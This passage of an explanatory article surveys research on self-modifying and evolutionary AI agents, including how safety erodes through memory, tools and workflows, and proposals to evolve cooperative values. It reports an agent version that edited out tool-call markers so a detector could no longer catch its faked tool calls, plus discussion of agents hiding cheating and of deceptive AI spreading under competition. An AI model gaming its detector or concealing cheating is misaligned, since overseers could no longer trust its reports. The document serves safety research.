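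The researchers ran a separate search for agents that did not fake tool calls. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three coding tasks. It earned one point on a task if the log contained no faked calls. Only then could it earn a second point, for using tools every time the system called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

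The search ran for 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67, the average of 2, 2 and 1. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls and tried ways of removing faked calls from the text. Version 114 scored 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. One of these replaced the markers with a record in a different format, although the instructions had forbidden changes to the markers. The detector relied on the markers, so it could no longer detect faked tool calls, and the model could go on making them.

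Version 114 was the better agent if judged only by its score. The researchers could see where the markers had disappeared because the archive links every version to its parent and to the exact edit between them. A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. The edit does not show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but the change raised the score either way.

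The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and found that this kind of hacking was more common when the code was visible. But the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers, much as GenProg's candidates could reach the stored answers. If the researchers had put that code where the agent couldn't edit it, this particular edit would have been impossible.

### Four routes to misevolution

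An agent can also become less safe without exploiting a flaw in its score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean unintended harm from an agent's changes to itself. They studied changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow. Many of their agents learn from experience without a population, so "evolution" has a broader meaning here than in evolutionary training. For three of these kinds of change, they measured how often the agent refused the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen.

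In Absolute-Zero, a model updates its weights by training on coding problems it writes itself. After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters refused 0.6 per cent of malicious requests, down from 31.3 per cent. A model with 14 billion parameters went from 32.5 to 5 per cent. Shao and colleagues observed such losses even when the self-written problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Both models refused less than a third of the requests before this training, so a model with stronger safety training might lose less. Extra safety training afterwards restored about 70 per cent of what a related model had lost on another safety test.

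**Memory.** An agent built on a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 SWE-bench problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. Adding these strategies to its prompt reduced its refusal rate on the malicious requests from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent. The attack succeeded in 20.6 per cent of cases, and the other 25 per cent were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The refusal rate rose to 66.9 per cent when the prompt described the memories as reference material and told the agent to decide independently.

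**Tools.** Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could write a reusable tool to do it. It then had to unpack a file that might contain a malicious path, such as one that overwrites system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In about half of these cases the saved tool was itself insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The main results don't include a comparison with agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so some of these failures may just reflect how often the models write insecure code.

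The workflow experiment comes closest to evolutionary training. A search program called AFlow started with a single call to a model, tried different ways of organising calls, and kept those that did well on ordinary coding problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although nothing in the workflow looked dangerous.

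Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose each answer independently has a 0.363 probability of being a refusal, and the selection step prefers any answer with code to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three answers are refusals, which has a probability of 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. Answers to the same request are not independent, but the result is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, which could be more harmful. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1 per cent.

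### Harm from harmless experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saved experience does harm through its content or only by making the prompt longer. The agents had saved experience only from harmless tasks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that use a web browser, this experience raised the success rate of the requests by 5 to 16 percentage points in five models. Equally long but uninformative additions to the instructions raised it by only 0 to 3 points, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase.

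Zhao and colleagues explain that such experience shows how to complete tasks but contains few examples of when to stop. They also inspected cases in which memory had turned a safe outcome into a harmful one. In up to 17 per cent of those on BrowserART, the agent had previously avoided the harm through clumsiness rather than refusal, and the memory had mainly corrected the format of its output. Saving examples of refusals as well made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests.

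### How SEABench attributes a failure

An agent may also fail a safety test after an update by chance, because its behaviour can vary from one run to the next. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each self-updating agent with a copy that never updates itself. Both act as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to her emails, calendar, bank records and other files. The updating agent first does five tasks, during which it may change its standing instructions, memory or tools. Both agents then take five safety tests with further updates switched off.

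They attribute a failure to the updates if it meets three conditions:

- the updating agent fails the test;
- the copy passes it;
- a judge model traces the failure to something the agent saved, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

Running the benchmark's 48 such sequences of tasks with three models gave 720 safety tests. The updating agents failed 316 of them and the copies failed none. They also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent.

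The zero is largely a product of the method, because a search program rewrote the tests, up to five times each, to find versions that the updating agent failed and the copy passed. The counts for all the versions it tried are more informative. The updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the copies failed 833 (24 per cent). Only the updating agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. These two numbers should be about equal if the updates made no difference and the search did not favour either outcome, so chance could account for roughly 242 of the 514.

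The remaining difference is much too large to be chance, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the updates, because the search targeted tests that only the updating agent would fail. SEABench is therefore better for finding examples of harmful updates than for estimating how common they are. Running each pair several times would help to rule out chance in individual cases. Identifying the update responsible would require comparing two agents that differ only in that update, which Das and colleagues leave to future work.

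In one example, an agent saved a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in all paperwork about benefits. Later, it wrote to the user's friend to say that the user might be late for dinner, and included the user's insurance and bank account numbers. A copy of the agent without the rule passed the same test, so the agent was probably not just obeying the test request, which had asked for these details.

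### Why a known failure can persist

A harmful change can persist after it is detected. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to edit small programs that must check permission before they act. The original program asked a central service every time, at a cost of 12 units. Some edited versions saved the service's answer and then checked only whether the permission's version number had changed, at a cost of 1 unit. These versions passed all the tests.

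The researchers then changed the rules so that one person's permission could depend on another's. If Ann gives Bob access and then loses her own, Bob should lose his too, but his permission's version number doesn't change. Programs that relied on this number kept acting for Bob, while the original program remained correct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 48 searches that used archive and selection code from either OpenEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program remained the top choice through 100 rounds because it kept a high score from before the rules changed. Each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the stored programs under the new rules and let the search continue, it selected no unsafe programs on the main tests. On separate tests with new combinations of events, the number of unsafe selections after 60 rounds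 fell from 25 to 3. All 22 failures came from searches with GPT-5.6 Sol. Searches with Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often produced programs that failed to do permitted work.

A failed program can also stay in use when its scores are up to date. A common rule keeps the current program if no new version passes the tests, even if the current program fails them too. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed. The rule always left the unsafe program running. Reverting to the original program instead restored safety in all 14 cases.

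Recovery also depended on which program the model edited next. After six rounds of editing the failed versions of 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe, compared with one when the model edited the originals instead. The advantage of editing the original nearly disappeared with stronger models, which repaired almost all the failed versions. Even so, some unsafe programs kept running during the repairs.

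Self-improvement was still useful with these precautions. In a larger experiment of 288 runs, the researchers either tested every version fully from the start or went back to an earlier version that still passed. Both approaches produced correct final programs in every run and cut the resources needed to run them by an average of 43 per cent or slightly more. That figure leaves out the resources used for testing, which exceed the savings unless each version does a lot of work before it is replaced. The experiments also began with a correct program and reliable tests, which developers of general-purpose agents seldom have.

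### Comparing the mechanisms

Selection favoured the edit that removed the markers in version 114, so stronger selection would have spread it faster. Agents can also forget safe behaviour when losing it does not improve their score, as with drift under evolution strategies. In the Price equation, safety can fall through changes between parent and child even when its covariance with score is zero. Shao and colleagues have not established whether selection or forgetting explains the lost refusals in Absolute-Zero, because practice at always producing code might also directly favour compliance.

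Bad lessons in memory are easier to undo, since the model's weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 scripted cases. Several leading models acted unsafely in more than 60 per cent of them when given the saved experience, while none of the seven did without it. Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund some time between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It saved the lesson that refunds earn good ratings, and its results on the safety tests fell sharply. The safety of models that trained themselves declined gradually over 200 steps. But the refund case was a single run with ten test questions, and it involved two mechanisms, since the lesson stored in memory came from a flawed score.

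| Mechanism | A check that could reveal it | A direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed score | Read the winner's code, or test it with a different detector | Move the scoring and its records out of the agent's reach |
| Forgetting | Repeat tests of refusals during training | Stop earlier, or add safety to the training |
| Bad lessons in memory | Run the agent with and without its memory | Delete or narrow the lesson |
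| Outdated scores | Run the current tests on the whole archive | Rescore the archive, and pause if nothing passes |

### Could self-improvement make agents safer?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that if the score included safety, agents might find better safeguards for themselves or become easier to understand. Isolated test environments (sandboxes) would limit damage during the search, and the archive would let people trace every change.

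The archive is the strongest part of this argument, because it exposed version 114 and because a developer can only go back to an earlier version that someone has kept. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses similar records to check the procedures an agent saves for reuse. One model reads each new procedure together with its history, including earlier revisions and any harm it has caused, and another deletes the unsafe parts. In tests where agents had previously completed malicious tasks, the system cut harm in later, harmless tasks from 21.3 to 4 per cent. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the history contributed.

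However, a record of changes helps only if someone recognises the harmful ones. The edit in version 114 was easier to recognise because it was short and the researchers knew that the markers mattered. The workflow that AFlow found would be harder to catch by reading, since asking for several answers and choosing the best is a normal way to improve an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine made the same kind of change to its own coding agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in those agents. They describe monitoring performance and code changes, but do not report testing whether the agents still refused malicious requests.

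A sandbox is similarly limited because it contains an agent's actions only during the search, and a saved rule or an insecure tool may do no harm until someone uses the agent outside it.

The evidence that such a search can improve safety is also thin. Version 96 only partly reduced faked tool calls, and it was scored on the same three tasks and by the same detector that had guided the search. A more convincing experiment would keep the detector and its markers outside the agent's code, then test the winner on new tasks with a different detector. It would also measure how often the agent refuses harmful requests before and after the search, in case it had become more honest about its tools but more willing to write malware.

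Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest keeping part of the system unmodifiable, so that this part can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. They also hope that later versions will rewrite their own training scripts and update the underlying model. An archive could still store every version of such a system, but developers couldn't find a missing safeguard by comparing the billions of weights in two versions, so they would have to rely much more on tests.

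## Proposals to evolve AI with cooperative or human values

Researchers mostly scored the self-rewriting agents only on their tasks, so selection did not favour safe behaviour. Several proposals would make selection also favour good conduct, either by copying the conditions in which human values evolved or by placing agents in societies where cooperation helps them succeed. The evidence for these proposals is mainly arguments, mathematical models and small simulations.

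### Re-creating the evolution of human values

Nobody knows how to write down human values in a form that an AI system would reliably follow. Evolution produced creatures with those values, and *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes imitating that process if other alignment research fails. Researchers would first identify the features of human evolution that shaped our values. Candidates include romantic bonds and the ability to learn what others think by questioning them. Researchers would then train simulated agents in a world with those features. As the agents approached human ability, people would selectively breed the ones that were cooperative, cautious and concerned for others. Finally, the agents would become more intelligent than humans and take over from us.

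The post puts the chance that this is a good idea at less than 20 per cent. It says that the agents are not expected to share our values exactly, and that a future about half as good as one with fully aligned AI would count as a success.

Much depends on whether small changes to the process would ruin the result. Many alignment researchers consider human values fragile, meaning that losing one of them could spoil everything. For example, a future with everything people value except novelty might consist of the same pleasant experience repeated forever. The post argues that a list of values can be fragile even if the process that produced it is robust. It suggests that fewer than 100 features of human evolution would quite possibly be enough, but gives no detailed argument for that number.

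The plan would also be slow. Simulated agents could save some time by loading memories instead of living through a twenty-year childhood, but the post still predicts that ordinary AI development would outcompete the method. Developers might agree to wait for it if it needed three times as much computing power, but probably not if it needed a thousand times as much. Researchers under pressure to save time might also drop a feature that the plan needs to achieve its purpose. One commenter objected that after enough such simplifications, people would just be training a network "to do things that seem nice, and hoping for the best".

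Selective breeding at the end could also favor agents that pass tests they should fail, even if the breeding is brief and stops before the agents surpass humans. The post considers deception unlikely to be a serious concern under those conditions, but Ofria's organisms passed such a test without any intention to deceive. Low intelligence therefore offers little protection, and brevity may not offer much more.

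Researchers could test the central assumption, that the chosen features are enough to produce human values, by running the whole process several times with the same features and different random seeds. If the agents from one run protected weaker strangers and the agents from another exploited them, the assumption would be false and the plan would have failed.

### Rewarding cooperation in simulated societies

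A less ambitious proposal recreates only the incentives for cooperation, not human history. The designer fills a simulated world with agents of very different abilities. Food is plentiful, but it takes several agents to gather it, so stealing gains little. Weak agents can join forces against a strong one, and every agent can expect to meet a stronger one eventually. Selection should then favour tit-for-tat, cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. It might also favour respect for weaker agents, since any agent may later be the weaker one. In one version, the trained agent would act as a conscience that sets goals for a more capable language model.

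The best argument for this approach is that altruism is hard to fake. An agent that only pretends to care has to keep track of who is watching and judge when it can safely cheat. Suppose that cheating gains an agent 2 points once, but getting caught loses it 2 points in each of the next 20 rounds because nobody will work with it. Getting caught then loses it 40 points in total, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent. An agent that judges such chances badly would do better never to cheat, so selection might favour a simple disposition to help over an elaborate calculation.

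The argument can fail if agents get better at hiding their cheating. In the same example, an agent that evolves a way to cut its chance of being caught from 10 to 3 per cent gains from cheating, and its descendants spread until others evolve better detection. Selection then favours still better deception. This arms race could produce agents that genuinely care for each other, or skilled liars who trust nobody. Humans evolved under similar pressures, and although most people have some real concern for others, few of us would trust a random stranger with control of nuclear weapons.

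Even sincere tit-for-tat can do harm. An agent that mistakes a friendly gesture for an attack will retaliate and regard its own violence as justified. If agents earn rewards by winning the approval of others, one of them could create many simple agents that always approve of it. Cooperation may also disappear when resources are scarcer than in training.

To find out what the agents have learned, a researcher could pair them with partners that cannot detect cheating, retaliate or return a favour. Agents that exploited these partners far more often than other partners would have learned when cooperation benefits them, and the proposal would have failed to give them concern for others. The researcher would have to keep this test out of training.

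### Softmax's organic alignment

Softmax is a research company that studies how groups of agents come to share goals. Its head is Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch who also briefly led OpenAI. *Humans are alignment generators* describes how his alignment research moved from language models to systems of many agents.

*Align to flourish*, Softmax's April 2025 mission statement, says that "organic alignment" occurs when individuals who depend on each other adopt the flourishing of their group as a shared goal. For example, a liver cell and a muscle cell do different work, but both serve the body. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system follows a person or a set of rules. It argues that hierarchy works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter than the people directing it.

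Softmax's plan starts with small groups of agents in simple, game-like worlds. The agents use reinforcement learning, and each has to find a role while the others are still learning theirs. If the groups become well aligned, Softmax will treat each group as a single larger agent and train these larger agents together. It hopes to repeat this until the agents can reach organic alignment with humans.

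*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a popular online poll to explain what Softmax thinks is missing from current training. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red is always safe for the individual, but if 40 per cent press blue, that 40 per cent die. Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, although small changes in wording could change their answers. Agarwal suspects that training on mathematics and code teaches models to find the best move for one player while treating everyone else's choice as fixed.

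The essay proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which models would train in environments where reputation, bargaining and the repair of trust have real consequences. It reports no results from such training. Softmax now runs online leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. These leagues could supply suitable environments, but many rank the players, and an agent can learn to win ranked matches without caring about a group.

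Agarwal acknowledges the risks. Bodies depend on cooperation between cells but still get cancer, and cooperative human societies have practised slavery and factory farming. Agents that train together might also learn to defect and hide their motives faster by practising on each other.

The comparison with cells is also weaker than it looks because a body's cells are nearly identical genetically, and most of them can pass on their genes only by helping the body reproduce. Humans and AI agents have no such common interest unless someone creates one. Softmax could test whether this matters by adding agents that stand in for humans to a group and gradually making them less useful to it. If the other agents kept supporting each other but abandoned the stand-ins, organic alignment would have failed as a way to protect people.

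### Competition and membership

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AI even if nobody wanted it. AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection, because developers base new systems on old ones and keep those that do well. Competing companies and armies will be under pressure to use whichever systems bring them the most success, including systems that deceive people or gain influence. Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense of traits that spread at the expense of others, so a system can be selfish without having any feelings about itself.

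Animals are still often altruistic, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of altruism would protect humans. Animals help relatives because they share genes with them, but AI systems will resemble other AI systems more than they resemble us. Animals also help partners who can return the favour, but humans may eventually have little to offer an AI system in return.

This suggests that a society of AI agents could be cooperative and still harm people, much as humans cooperate to run factory farms. Designers could try to prevent this by including human stand-ins in the simulation. One suggestion is to give some agents states that nobody can copy, like those of human minds, and to penalise all agents whenever one of these stand-ins is harmed. But the simulation would have to mark the stand-ins, and people outside it have no such mark. An agent might also learn to protect whatever resembles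 the stand-ins, even if it is very unlike a person.

Hendrycks's conclusion depends on what buyers, voters and regulators reward. If AI systems that refused profitable but harmful work kept their share of a competitive market for years, that would be evidence against his conclusion, at least for that market.

### A lineage that divides its copies

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what selection favours when the environment rewards good conduct only some of the time. They model a lineage, which consists of an agent and its copies. In each generation, all copies face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending someone a confidential document and withholding it.

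In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and proper conduct in the other 20 per cent. The copies have to act before they know which kind of generation it is. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose that each of them leaves two offspring, and that a share f of the lineage does the task. The lineage then grows by a factor of 2f in a task generation and 2(1 − f) in a conduct generation. In the long run,

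growth factor per generation = (2f)^0.8 × (2(1 − f))^0.2

| Share that does the task | Factor in a task generation | Factor in a conduct generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | −21% |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | Dies at the first conduct generation |

Ten typical generations include eight task generations and two conduct generations. Over that period, the lineage with an 80/20 split grows by a factor of 1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9, or about 21 per cent per generation. No other split gives faster growth. The all-task lineage doubles every generation until the first conduct generation, on average the fifth, kills all of it. A gambler who always bets everything on the favourite eventually loses everything for the same reason.

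Brennan and colleagues prove that the fastest-growing lineage always takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. If people never reward the task in some situation, a lineage grows fastest when none of its copies do the task there. This looks encouraging because selection would then produce behaviour that reflects human judgments.

However, the result depends on the same action being rewarded for all copies. If each copy served a different customer and the customers' wishes were independent, an all-task lineage would grow by a steady 60 per cent per generation and outgrow every other lineage. If the rewarded action is common to all copies half of the time, the best share is 88 per cent. The main example therefore fits a model that faces one regulator better than one that faces millions of separate customers.

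A strategy that is best for the lineage can also be worse for the people the lineage serves. In the 80/20 lineage, a copy takes the rewarded action 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a copy that always does the task takes it 80 per cent of the time. Most users would presumably prefer the second copy, or better still, one that asked them what they wanted, though the model does not allow that option.

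### Socialization and how it wears off

A designer seldom knows in advance how often people will want each action. One solution is to give the agent two objectives with fixed weights, but such an agent will break a rule if the task is valuable enough. In one of Brennan and colleagues' calculated examples, people never want a certain rule broken. With the best-fitting weights, the agent still breaks it about 29 per cent of the time when the task's value is 3, and more than 99 per cent of the time when the value is 6.

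They compare this with an agent that learns from experience. For each kind of situation, it counts how often the environment has rewarded the task. In the simplest version,

chance of doing the task = (1 + number of task rewards) ÷ (2 + number of encounters)

Brennan and colleagues call this learning *socialization* when people supply the rewards. An agent that has met a situation 100 times, and seen people reward proper conduct every time, has a 1/102 chance (about 1 per cent) of breaking the rule. The formula does not include the value of the task, so offering a more valuable task does not make the agent more likely to break the rule.

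Selection can produce the same result without any individual learning. Suppose that in each lineage of a very large population, a fixed share of copies does the task, and that every share from none to all is equally common at the start. As some lineages grow and others shrink, the population's average follows exactly the same formula. The mix of surviving lineages acts as the memory, so a population that lost diversity would presumably lose some of what it had learned.

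Socialization also wears off. Suppose the agent moves to a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it completed the task. Each encounter there adds a task reward to the count, so after 100 encounters with human judges and 100 with the scorer, the agent breaks the rule half the time.

The first violation usually comes much earlier. During the task-only training, the chance of a violation is 1/102 at the first encounter, 2/103 at the second, 3/104 at the third, and so on. By the twelfth encounter, a violation is more likely than not to have occurred.

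| Encounters with human judges | Task-only encounters until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Task-only encounters until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much socialization therefore delays the first violation only about ninefold. The first violation comes sooner when many copies run at once. If 100 copies act at every encounter, the 37 in the last row falls to about 4.

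These figures assume that the agent forgets nothing. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards each new reward. Seven task-only encounters are enough to make it break the rule at least half the time, however long people have socialized it. This agent adapts faster when people's judgments change, but it keeps following the rule only if people keep judging it. An agent that forgets nothing is slower to correct. If it spends its first 100 encounters with the task-only scorer, it needs about 100 with people before it follows the rule even half the time.

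### When a fixed prohibition does better

When an agent learns by counting, its chance of breaking a rule shrinks but never reaches zero. A prohibition removes the action altogether, and later training cannot weaken the prohibition. But the agent also cannot learn that a prohibition was mistaken.

Brennan and colleagues compare a prohibition with learners that start from different assumptions. A learner with a strong assumption behaves at first as if it had already seen people reject the action about 10,000 times. The table covers 139 encounters with one situation, and its last two columns are for 100 copies running together.

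| Starting point | Average violations, if people never want the action | Chance of surviving, if any violation ends the deployment | Chance of surviving, if people want the action 5 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong assumption | 4.5 | Below 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong assumption against the action | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition therefore does better when the designer can be sure that people will never want the action, especially if one violation would be disastrous. It does badly in the last column because a deployment ends if people want the action and no copy takes it.

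That assumption is harsh, because a customer whose assistant refuses a reasonable request may be annoyed but will often keep using it. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that refuse keep some of their offspring, never taking the action can be best even though people occasionally want it. The case for prohibitions is therefore probably stronger for many real products than it appears in the last column.

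### What small neural networks learned

To see whether neural networks behave like their counting agent, Brennan and colleagues trained small networks in a world of 144 situations. In 60 of these, there was a rule that people never wanted broken. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. In each group, some networks trained only on the newest observation and others also trained on their whole history, a technique called replay.

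The predicting network with replay came close to human reward frequencies in all the situations, and came closer than the counting agent did. The researchers then trained every network with the task-only scorer. After about 21 encounters per situation, the network with replay broke the rules 12 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the counting agent. The predicting networks without replay broke the rules more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four encounters per situation.

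Replay also preserved bad habits. When task-only training came first, the predicting network with replay still broke the rules about 10 per cent of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards. In the predicting network without replay, the rate fell below that level within about 30 generations.

The reinforcement networks came to always choose the action people rewarded more often. They did badly by the researchers' measure because a lineage that never varies its behaviour eventually dies out. But the reinforcement network with replay never broke the rules in familiar situations, even after the task-only training, so a developer who cares more about the rules than about the growth of a lineage might prefer it. However, when the researchers raised the value of the task to twice the highest value in training, it broke a rule 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the predicting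 network with replay.

In one attempt to help, the researchers gave a predicting network without replay an extra input that marked the situations where people never wanted the rule broken. At the highest task value, this network broke the rule 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the same kind of network without the extra input.

These experiments test how individual networks learn, but not how populations evolve, because the networks did not reproduce. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating them with a language model. If a model with replay lost its good conduct as quickly as one without, their account of memory would not hold for language models. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes honest and accurate rewards. An agent that manipulates its evaluator, as in many of the cases above, would become socialized to whatever behaviour earned the false reward.

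### Constitutions that have to survive competition

Brennan and colleagues let the environment reward good conduct directly. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies a harder case, in which agents always have to give something up to help people. Humans choose the agents' initial principles and then lose control, so the agents have to police each other. Each agent has a *constitution*, a short list of written principles that a language model reads before every decision.

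The agents run 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. In each round, barley farms meet hops farms, and each pair can make beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. New farms replace 40 of the existing ones every round. The more a farm invests, the more likely its constitution is to pass to a new farm. A language model also revises every constitution after each round, and each constitution has a 25 per cent chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch.

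All the farms in a run began with the same constitution. Chassang compared four.

- Altruists give at least half of their beer to humans.
- Altruistic enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that do not promise to give at least 40 per cent.
- Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that lack a rule like their own about whom to trade with.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers relax their trading rules when the average farm gives less than 40 per cent, and give 30 per cent instead of half when a partner does not commit to sharing.

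A farm that gives away half its beer has only half as much to invest, so selfish farms outcompete altruistic ones. Other farms can punish selfish farms by refusing to trade with them, but this enforcement can break down. Suppose every farm shares and refuses to trade with farms that don't. A farm that stops checking whether its partners share still shares its own beer, so everyone still trades with it, and nothing stops its descendants from spreading. Once enough farms have stopped checking, selfish farms can spread too. Norm enforcers prevent this by also refusing to trade with farms that don't check.

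Chassang proves that norm enforcers can resist selfish farms only while those farms are a small enough share of the population. If s is the share that enforcers give to humans, selfish farms start to win once they make up more than (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s) of the population. When s is one half, this threshold is one third. With continual mutation, the population will eventually cross the threshold by chance, and enforcers then need a two-thirds majority to recover. Selfish farms therefore dominate a large population in the long run.

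In the simplest version of the theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid this trap because they give and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority. Until then, they behave like selfish farms and so lose nothing to them. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, every farm is a pragmatic enforcer at least half of the time.

Chassang tested the four constitutions in ten runs of 100 rounds each.

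| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers gave the most, though their lead over each of the other two kinds was borderline significant, with p-values of about 0.05.

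Sharing declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6 per cent in the runs that began with altruists, altruistic enforcers or norm enforcers. The promises to humans usually disappeared gradually, as revisions weakened them, added conditions or replaced them with advice about seeds and growth. Some of this decline may come from the rewriting itself and not from selection, since a language model that repeatedly edits a short list of principles for productivity could drop one even if following it did not hurt the farm. Farms that reproduce regardless of how much they invest would help to separate the two causes, but the main experiments do not include them.

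None of the four constitutions has succeeded if success means that sharing survives indefinitely. The pragmatic one slowed the decline, which could still be valuable if humans used the time to intervene. Even this benefit would not hold up if the pragmatic constitution lost its lead when mutation was less frequent. Chassang set high rates of mutation and replacement to reduce the computation the simulations needed, so longer runs with lower rates would help show whether the lead persists.

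The trading rules also require each farm to see its partner's real constitution. A farm that could show one constitution and follow another could trade with enforcers while keeping all its beer. Chassang suggests that agents could judge their partners by observed choices instead. Selection might then favour agents that share only when others are watching, and enforcement would again depend on detecting deception faster than it evolves.

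## When a failed experiment is informative

We can't learn much from the decline in sharing in Chassang's simulations about whether competition erodes good values until someone separates the effect of competition from that of the rewriting.

### What to check before blaming the idea

A failed run counts against an idea only if the idea predicted a different result. If a simulation of human evolution produced selfish agents, a supporter of the idea being tested could always reply that the simulation left out some important feature of our past. That reply is much less convincing if the researchers wrote down beforehand which features should be enough and which result would prove them wrong.

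The experiment also needs a control without selection, in which candidates vary and reproduce as usual but the score does not affect which ones become parents. If a change also appears in the control, selection is not needed to explain it. SEABench's comparison of a self-updating agent with a copy that never updates follows the same logic. Repeated runs are necessary too, because a single run can fail by bad luck.

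It is hard to tell a bad idea from a bad implementation. When GenProg produced no patches under the corrected tests, Qi and colleagues could only suggest reasons. A further experiment could put a half-finished correct repair into the population. If selection discarded it, the fitness score was giving the search too little guidance. If the search kept and completed it, the original difficulty was reaching the half-finished stage.

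### Evolution against independent sampling at equal cost

When a language model writes the candidate programs, a natural control is to ask the same model for many independent programs and keep the best. Researchers usually allow both methods the same number of programs, but Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that evolved programs use more tokens. The prompt for an evolved program contains its parent and part of the archive, while the prompt for an independent one contains only the task.

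The analysis covered 600 runs of 200 rounds each. Three evolutionary systems, all using GPT-5 mini, ran 40 times on each of five tasks. An evolved program took about 28,000 tokens on average and an independent one about 5,000, so 40 million tokens would be enough for roughly 1,400 evolved programs or 8,000 independent ones.

The table gives evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, after the researchers removed programs that had exploited the scorer. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

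| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle is large) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Planning cheap data transfers | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

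At equal cost, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. A researcher who ran only the evolutionary search on the last task would have credited evolution with a result that independent sampling also achieved.

A broken scorer seems to have inflated evolution's advantage over sampling far more than counting programs instead of tokens did. Oved and colleagues say the advantage is often an artifact of the counting, but in their own figures, switching to tokens lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.085 to 1.069, so most of the margins were small to begin with. On transaction scheduling, one system appeared to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the ratio was 1.02.

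Only 3 of the 120 runs on that task ended with this exploit. But if each run has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding an exploit that beats every honest program, a researcher who reports the best of 40 runs will report an exploit about 64 per cent of the time. Repeating an experiment therefore helps only if the researcher looks at all the runs and checks the best one.

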